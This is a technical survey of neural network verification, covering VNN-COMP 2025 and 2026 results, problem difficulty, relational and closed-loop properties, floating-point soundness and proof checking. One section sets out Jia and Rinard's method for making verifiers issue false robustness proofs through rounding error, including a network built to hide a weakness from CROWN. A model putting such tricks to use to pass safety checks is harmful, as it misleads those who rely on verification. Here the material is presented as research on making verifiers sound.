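α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. In 2025 it settled 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the regular track, or 95.4%, according to the tables in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NeuralSAT settled 90.3% and PyRAT 77.5%.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 93.8%, and received credit for all 245 in the extended track. The lower percentage does not mean that the tool got worse, because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 and took in several hard ones. The next table gives the number of correct verdicts on selected benchmarks:

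| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 963 |
| Drone controller stability | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 |
| Certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 |
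| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| All regular benchmarks | 3,373 | 3,164 | 3,108 | 2,679 | 2,637 |

Almost a third of the problems come from the sentence classifiers, which are small networks with 30 inputs. Without those problems, α,β-CROWN's share drops to 90.9%.

α,β-CROWN's developers proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, which might seem to favour their tool. But it had the top score on all 17 of the others, and the only three on which it fell short came from its own team.

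Vibecheck, which placed second, was new in 2026. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines bound propagation, α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. Building a verifier close to the state of the art evidently no longer takes years of programming, at least when the methods are already public.

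The aircraft networks show progress over the longest period. When researchers first checked ten safety properties of these networks in 2017, the queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them.

Progress from one year to the next is harder to measure. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 129 problems in 2025 and 160 in 2026, but the sampled images seem to have changed. NeuralSAT also rose from 112 to 137, even though the two competition reports list the same version of its code, so easier images may explain most of α,β-CROWN's gain. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN rose from 175 to 177 while NeuralSAT fell from 153 to 136, which suggests that α,β-CROWN itself improved somewhat.

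### Which methods the leaders use

α,β-CROWN combines most of the techniques that have come up so far: adjustable slopes, split multipliers, cuts from CPLEX and from verified subproblems, and clipping. For small networks it can also use a mixed-integer solver. NeuralSAT adds clause learning to bound propagation. PyRAT and CORA, which came third and sixth in 2026, represent the possible values of each layer with zonotopes, but they too split inputs or neurons. Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent, implements β-CROWN's bounds with another GPU library and came seventh.

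None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions Lagrangian decomposition. Its influence on the leading tools is indirect, through BaDNB's branching rule, FSB.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, helps show how much branching contributes. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Some of the gap in proofs has other causes, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and has no results on several benchmarks. It also proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where the benchmark excludes properties that plain CROWN can prove. However, it settled 149 of 150 problems on a malware benchmark, so that benchmark now barely distinguishes between good verifiers.

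### What makes a problem hard

Of the 209 regular problems that α,β-CROWN left unsettled in 2026, 190 came from five image benchmarks: vision transformers (77), CIFAR-100 (40), a set of fully connected classifiers (28), TinyImageNet (23) and certified training (22). The vision transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks had a limit of 100 seconds per problem, so some of these failures might disappear with more time.

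The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters, while some networks in a benchmark of two-level lattice networks have 67 million. Five tools solved every problem in the lattice benchmark. Its networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region finely.

The number of unstable ReLUs matters more, since each one adds relaxation error and a possible split. ReluSplitter, a benchmark from George Mason University, shows this by rewriting networks so that stable neurons become unstable while the network's function stays the same. The running example can illustrate the idea. For x between 0 and 2, neuron 1 is active and equals x. The expression

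1 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x)

also equals x, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. At x = 1, their triangles allow the expression to reach 1.5. If it replaces neuron 1, with its ReLUs kept separate from neuron 2, the triangle bound on this subproblem falls from 0.25 to −0.25. The verifier must then split again to prove a property that hasn't changed.

A larger perturbation widens the intermediate bounds, which makes more neurons unstable and enlarges their triangles. Yet problems with larger perturbations aren't always harder in practice, because developers train networks for the perturbation they expect. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the certified training benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images for six networks. All six have seven layers and use a training method that makes robustness easier to prove. The columns after the first give shares of all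 test images:

| Network and perturbation | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wider | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks trained for the larger perturbation caused far fewer timeouts, probably because their training suppressed unstable neurons more strongly. That training also made them much less accurate.

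For the smaller perturbation, widening the network more than doubled the timeouts, so it is unclear which network is more robust. The verifier proved 66.0% of images robust for the narrower network and 60.3% for the wider one, but if every image that timed out were robust, the wider network would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%. The timeouts across all six networks add up to about 35 days of computation.

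The evidence about depth is less clear. In principle, each layer's relaxation error loosens the bounds of later layers, but OVAL Deep is easier than Base for every verifier in the first table. Each property has its own perturbation size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

The type of nonlinearity also matters. Transformers multiply values that both depend on the input, and a verifier has to relax these products as well as the activation functions. The traffic-sign networks round many of their internal values to −1 or +1, and no tool proved any property of them in the 2025 or 2026 competitions. Most of those properties are false, so there may be little to prove. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 problems.

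Finally, a tiny network can be hard to verify if the property covers a large region. The drone controller benchmark lists a network of only 275 parameters. The benchmark's properties cover ring-shaped regions of the drone's possible states instead of small neighbourhoods, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of them.

### The largest networks verified so far

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million ReLUs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of this network, with an average time limit of 20 minutes.

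These proofs cover narrow conditions. Some properties let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. When the allowed changes are small and limited to a few pixels, most of the network's neurons stay stable, and the remaining problem may be smaller than one on OVAL Base. The eighteen properties also don't measure how often VGG16 is robust on ordinary images.

Other large networks were tested under similar conditions. A benchmark of image generators includes networks with up to 68 million parameters, but they have only five inputs, and each property restricts these to small ranges. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 problems. In the MetaRoom benchmark, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters recognise indoor objects while the camera moves. The leading tools settled 99 of its 100 problems, but the camera movements given as examples are only 0.01 millimetres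 and 0.00025 degrees.

The networks are usually smaller when all pixels of an image can change. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the CIFAR-100 problems and 88.5% of the TinyImageNet problems.

Networks in practical use are often much larger. A standard vision transformer has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. The two in the competition have two and three layers, less than a thousandth as many parameters, and a simpler component in place of layer normalisation. Both classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even on these small networks, α,β-CROWN settled only 61.5% of the problems, for perturbations of 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but no other tool came close, and ACT's results elsewhere don't suggest such a lead. The largest openly available language models have around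 a trillion parameters, several thousand times as many as VGG16, and no benchmark in the competition resembles them.

### Properties that compare two runs

Some requirements concern two runs of a network instead of one. Global robustness, for example, requires any two inputs at most ε apart to give outputs at most δ apart throughout a large region, not only around one chosen input.

A verifier can handle such a property by placing two copies of the network side by side, but relaxing each copy separately loses the connection between them. SABRE, the verifier from *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, therefore adds variables for the difference between the two copies of each neuron. It splits on the sign of this difference, so the neuron's input rises from the first run to the second in one subproblem and falls in the other. It chooses a split by estimating each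 candidate's effect from a dual problem, much as BaBSR does.

In the paper's small example, splitting a single neuron gave a range of −0.15 to 0.15 for the difference between the outputs. Splitting on the difference of that neuron narrowed the range to between −0.067 and 0.15. The paper tests SABRE on 817 problems and reports that it solves more of them, and faster, than verifiers that split individual neurons.

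SABRE is not complete, however. The running example's slope is always between −1 and 1, so two inputs at most ε apart give outputs at most ε apart. If the input rises by d, SABRE's relaxation lets each ReLU's output rise by anything from 0 to d. The change in f is minus the rise of z₁ plus twice the rise of z₂, so the relaxation allows it to reach 2d. For small ε, the triangles on the individual neurons don't exclude this. Both neurons' input differences equal d, whose sign is already fixed, so there are no difference signs left to split on. A complete method would also have to split the neurons themselves.

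The competition has started to include properties of this kind. In 2026 it introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a specification format that can refer to several networks or several runs of one. Two new benchmarks in the extended track use it for the aircraft networks. On the first, which tests monotonicity, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties. On the second, isomorphic_acasxu, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 problems, 46 of them with proofs, while PyRAT settled 40 and Vibecheck 38.

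### Controllers in a feedback loop

When a network steers a vehicle, its output changes the vehicle's state, which becomes the network's next input. Safety then depends on many steps in a row. Typically, the vehicle must reach a goal region and never enter an unsafe one.

Most earlier verifiers for such systems took one of two approaches. Some computed the set of possible states one step at a time, which is fast but becomes imprecise as errors accumulate. Others encoded the controller and the equations of motion for all the steps as a single mixed-integer program, which is precise but too slow for large networks. CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound algorithm by Akinwande and colleagues, also treats all the steps together, but uses bound propagation on a GPU.

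CLIPPER derives its adjustable linear bounds on the equations of motion from piecewise-linear bounds on a grid of points. For any chosen slope, it finds the highest line with that slope that stays below the lower bound at every grid point.

For example, a verifier might need a linear lower bound on a drag term −v² for speeds v between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2. The line −2v is exact at both ends but too low by 1 at v = 1. If the verifier splits the range at v = 1, it can use −v on the left and 2 − 3v on the right, which are both exact at that point. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier verifiers for these systems.

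Some closed-loop problems already fit the standard form. The drone benchmark puts the controller, the motion and a stability condition into a single ReLU network, which an ordinary complete verifier can handle. To do this, it replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The proofs are therefore about that approximation, and applying them to the drone itself would also require a bound on the approximation error.

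## Can a "verified" verdict be trusted?

Weak duality guarantees a valid bound for every permitted choice of multipliers, but only in exact arithmetic. Verifiers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of every operation. They can also contain bugs. The deployed network rounds too, so a correct proof about its formulas may not hold for the program that runs.

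### How rounding turns a negative bound positive

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a lower bound is the sum of five terms:

0.004 + 0.004 + 1.00 − 1.00 − 0.009.

The exact sum is −0.001, so the bound does not verify the subproblem. Working from left to right, the computer gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Subtracting 1.00 leaves 0.01, and subtracting 0.009 leaves 0.001. Because this result is positive, the verifier discards the subproblem, although it may contain a counterexample. If the computer starts with 1.00 instead, it rounds away both small terms and gets −0.009.

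If the last term is instead 0.007 and the sum is a network's output for some input, the exact output is 0.001, so a proof that it is non-negative is correct. But a program that starts with 1.00 returns −0.007. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that, because of such differences, verifiers are wrong to bound the full-precision model instead of the deployed one.

Single precision, the usual format on GPUs, keeps about seven significant digits. Its rounding errors are much smaller, but they can accumulate because one neuron may add up thousands of products.

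Rounding errors in the search for multipliers do not invalidate the bound, because any multiplier with the correct sign gives a valid bound. Only errors in the final evaluation of the bound, or in the intermediate bounds it uses, can lead to a false proof. Even then, a bound that is slightly too high causes a false proof only if the subproblem contains a real counterexample. A loose relaxation usually leaves a gap between the bound and the true minimum that is much larger than the rounding error. Tighter bounds reduce this accidental safety margin.

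### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses Gurobi to solve a mixed-integer program. They trained ordinary robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and then searched for images on which the verifier was wrong:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just judges the network robust on it.
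2. Use the verifier to find the permitted perturbation that brings the network closest to a mistake.
3. Make random changes of about two ten-millionths to the pixel values until the network misclassifies the image.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five ways of running the convolutions, 320 cases in all. The attack succeeded in 82. Winograd, a fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these. They chose images at the edge of robustness, so the success rate is weak evidence of how often MIPVerify errs on ordinary images.

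This attack failed against CROWN because CROWN's bounds are looser. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard then built a network to make CROWN give a wrong verdict. One class has a constant score of 10⁻⁷, and the other class's score comes from a ReLU whose bias keeps it just inactive in exact arithmetic. CROWN finds that the ReLU is always inactive and reports the network as robust. But in all five implementations, rounding activates the ReLU on some inputs and changes the classification. Someone who submits a network for approval could use this trick to hide a weakness.

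### Benchmarks with hidden counterexamples

Bugs are a separate risk, and on hard problems they are difficult to notice. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is right.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training networks with planted counterexamples. The training pushes each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs by a small margin and to classify everything nearby correctly. The benchmark keeps only the planted counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find, which leaves 206 across 26 small networks. It also includes properties with no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

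Three of the four verifiers they tested reported false proofs:

| Verifier | False proofs | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh activations, vision transformers |
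| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

No tool reported a false proof on the fully connected networks or the plain convolutional networks with ReLUs. Most of the methods since 2020 were designed for these networks.

The pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, the library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image, and the library handled every such layer as if the window moved by its own width. The developers have since fixed the bug. Because the two tools shared it, their agreement was no evidence that either was right. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

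### Wrong verdicts in the competition

The competition reports count wrong results on the regular track, but the counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. A dash means that the tool did not take part:

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
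| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

The 2025 results have two columns because the organisers found that the same counterexample can give different outputs on different hardware. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, they scored everything twice, the second time accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. More proofs counted as wrong under this tolerance, perhaps including some correct ones. If the constant in the running example were 1.0000005 instead of 1.25, the minimum would be 0.0000005 and the property would hold, but x = 1 would still count as a counterexample with the tolerance.

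The 2026 rules remove this contradiction. A counterexample's input must satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

Agate has the largest count in the table, but its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, so the count is not evidence of false proofs. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) explains that NeuralSAT and CORA lost points that year over a minor difference in output format, although their verdicts were correct.

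NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong results in 2026, 86 on the sentence classifiers and eight on a new version of SoundnessBench. On the sentence classifiers, it earned 9,630 points for correct verdicts and lost 12,900 in penalties, so its score for that benchmark was zero. Without the penalties on these two benchmarks, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

α,β-CROWN's one wrong result was also on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed. It settled 59 of the 60 problems correctly. All 14 of SuperSimple's were on a benchmark that translates 3SAT formulas into networks, so that the organisers know every correct verdict in advance.

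A wrong verdict loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. But a false proof loses points only if someone has a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for an entire vision transformer benchmark, and the organisers later found them unsound. ACT's 200 reported proofs on the vision transformers earned full marks because nobody had produced a counterexample, so the score does not show that they are correct.

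Some tools report proofs without guaranteeing that the property holds. SobolBox searches for the network's extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports a proof if the outputs it finds satisfy the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". They still count as proofs in the scores unless a counterexample contradicts them.

### Checks that work with fast GPU bounds

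Counterexamples are easy to check, whatever method found them. One pass through the network is enough, preferably on the hardware and software that the deployed system will use.

Bounds can be partly checked in the same way. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether every neuron's value lies within its computed bounds. A value outside them reveals an error, but finding no such value does not show that the bounds hold for untested inputs.

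The verifier could also add a safety margin by requiring a bound of at least 0.001 instead of 0, or by verifying a slightly larger region than the user needs. Both methods work with GPU bounds and take no extra time per subproblem, but they may need more splits, and the verifier can't prove properties whose true minimum is smaller than the margin. Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary margin guarantees nothing, because a network's designer can multiply the scores and their rounding errors by any factor. The margin is safe only if someone has proved that the total rounding error is smaller.

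Double precision, which α,β-CROWN supports, makes rounding errors much smaller but does not remove them. The attack on MIPVerify succeeded even though Gurobi was already using double precision.

### Rounding in the safe direction

With directed rounding, the computer rounds every step of a lower bound down and every step of an upper bound up. In the first example, 1.008 becomes 1.00 instead of 1.01, and the final result is −0.009. This is a valid but loose lower bound on the exact sum, −0.001.

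The technique suits bound propagation, which consists mostly of additions and multiplications. But the technique requires control over the rounding of every operation, which fast GPU matrix routines usually don't provide. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for its CPU version. In 2026, PyRAT entered the competition on a machine with a GPU.

Under weak duality, any feasible multipliers give a valid bound, so the GPU could search for them in ordinary arithmetic. A slower program could then evaluate the final bound of each discarded subproblem once, with directed rounding. It would also have to recompute the intermediate bounds safely. None of the 2026 tool descriptions mentions such a step.

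To also cover the deployed network, the analysis must account for rounding in that particular implementation. Changing the convolution algorithm or moving to a lower-precision chip could invalidate the result. Exact rational arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this problem, and Jia and Rinard expect it to be too slow. They suggest quantised networks as an alternative. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, the program can round away small errors, so the verifier and the network compute the same values. But developers must then train and deploy a different kind of network.

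The problem also affects zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a property of its network without revealing the weights. These proofs use fixed-point arithmetic, which loses even more precision. *Azkaban* (2026) finds this flaw in earlier systems and fixes it with interval arithmetic that accounts for the rounding.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A mature verifier is too large and complicated for anyone to prove its code correct, but it can write out a proof of its verdict for a small, separate program to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that users then have to trust only the checker.

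Marabou can produce such proofs. Each one is a copy of the search tree with a list of weights at every leaf. By Farkas's lemma, if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. The checker checks that the splits cover all cases and that the weighted sum at each leaf gives such a contradiction.

In the running example, one split on neuron 1 is enough to prove that f is never negative. If neuron 1 is inactive, f is 1.25 + 2z₂, and z₂ ≥ 0 gives f ≥ 1.25. If it is active, adding z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ x − 1 gives 2z₂ ≥ x − 1, so f = 1.25 − x + 2z₂ ≥ 0.25. Both bounds contradict the assumption that f is negative. Checking the proof takes a few additions, even if finding the weights for combining the inequalities took a long search.

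Real proofs are much larger, partly because Marabou also records a lemma whenever it tightens a neuron's bounds, and each lemma needs its own weights. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace which lemmas each leaf depends on and delete the rest. They then look for lemmas that a leaf uses but does not need. For example, if a weighted sum gives 0 ≤ −2 and dropping a lemma weakens this to 0 ≤ −1, the result is still a contradiction.

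Isac and colleagues presented the method at a conference in January 2026. The table gives averages before and after minimisation with their preferred version. Proof size is the number of leaves and lemmas:

| Benchmark | Proof size | Verification time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 s | 66 → 8 s |
| Control certificates | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 s | 14 → 3 s |
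| MNIST classifier | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 s | 1,633 → 365 s |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 → 34,847 | 60.9 → 60.0 s | 2.7 → 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.55 → 0.59 s | 0.32 → 0.11 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 → 10,063 | 14.7 → 15.9 s | 5.9 → 1.0 s |

Minimisation made proofs 37% to 82% smaller. Verification took 7% to 20% longer on five benchmarks and slightly less time on the wine classifier. Before minimisation, checking a proof for the MNIST classifier took longer than finding it.

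Memory was the other obstacle. On the aircraft networks, the original version ran out of its 16 GB on 57 of 180 queries. Deleting unused lemmas prevented all of these failures and raised the number of proofs from 82 to 107.

These experiments used a linear programming solver on a single processor core, with up to five hours per query on the larger networks. They included every competition benchmark on which this version of Marabou was reasonably practical, and none of those networks is close in size to the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet ones. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a way to use faster tools. Any verifier, including one on a GPU, can first check the property on a simplified network. A proof-producing verifier repeats the check only if the first one succeeds, and a second proof shows that the simplification was valid.

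A GPU verifier could also save its own multipliers as a proof, since they are the same kind of weights that Farkas's lemma requires. With 100,000 leaves and one four-byte number at each leaf for each of the 3,172 ReLUs in OVAL Base, the proof would take about 1.3 GB, not counting proofs of the intermediate bounds. The competition's organisers list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal.

The checker must also be reliable. Marabou's built-in checker is part of the same software as the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a later checker for Marabou's proofs as the first certified one for neural network verification. Even a certified checker establishes only that the property holds for the network as a mathematical function, and does not cover rounding in the deployed program.

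### A correct verdict on too narrow a property

A verifier can also correctly prove a property that is not the one the user intended. One cause is an error in translating the specification. The older version of the competition's specification format had no precisely defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. A proof checker that starts from the translated problem would not detect such an error. The 2026 version has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

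The file may also match what its author intended and still cover too little. The sentence-classifier benchmark includes a network that should recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Its developers generated variations of each question, converted them to points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box around those points. A proof covers every point in the box, but a person may phrase the question in a way the developers did not generate. If the resulting point lies outside the box, the network may misclassify it without contradicting the proof.
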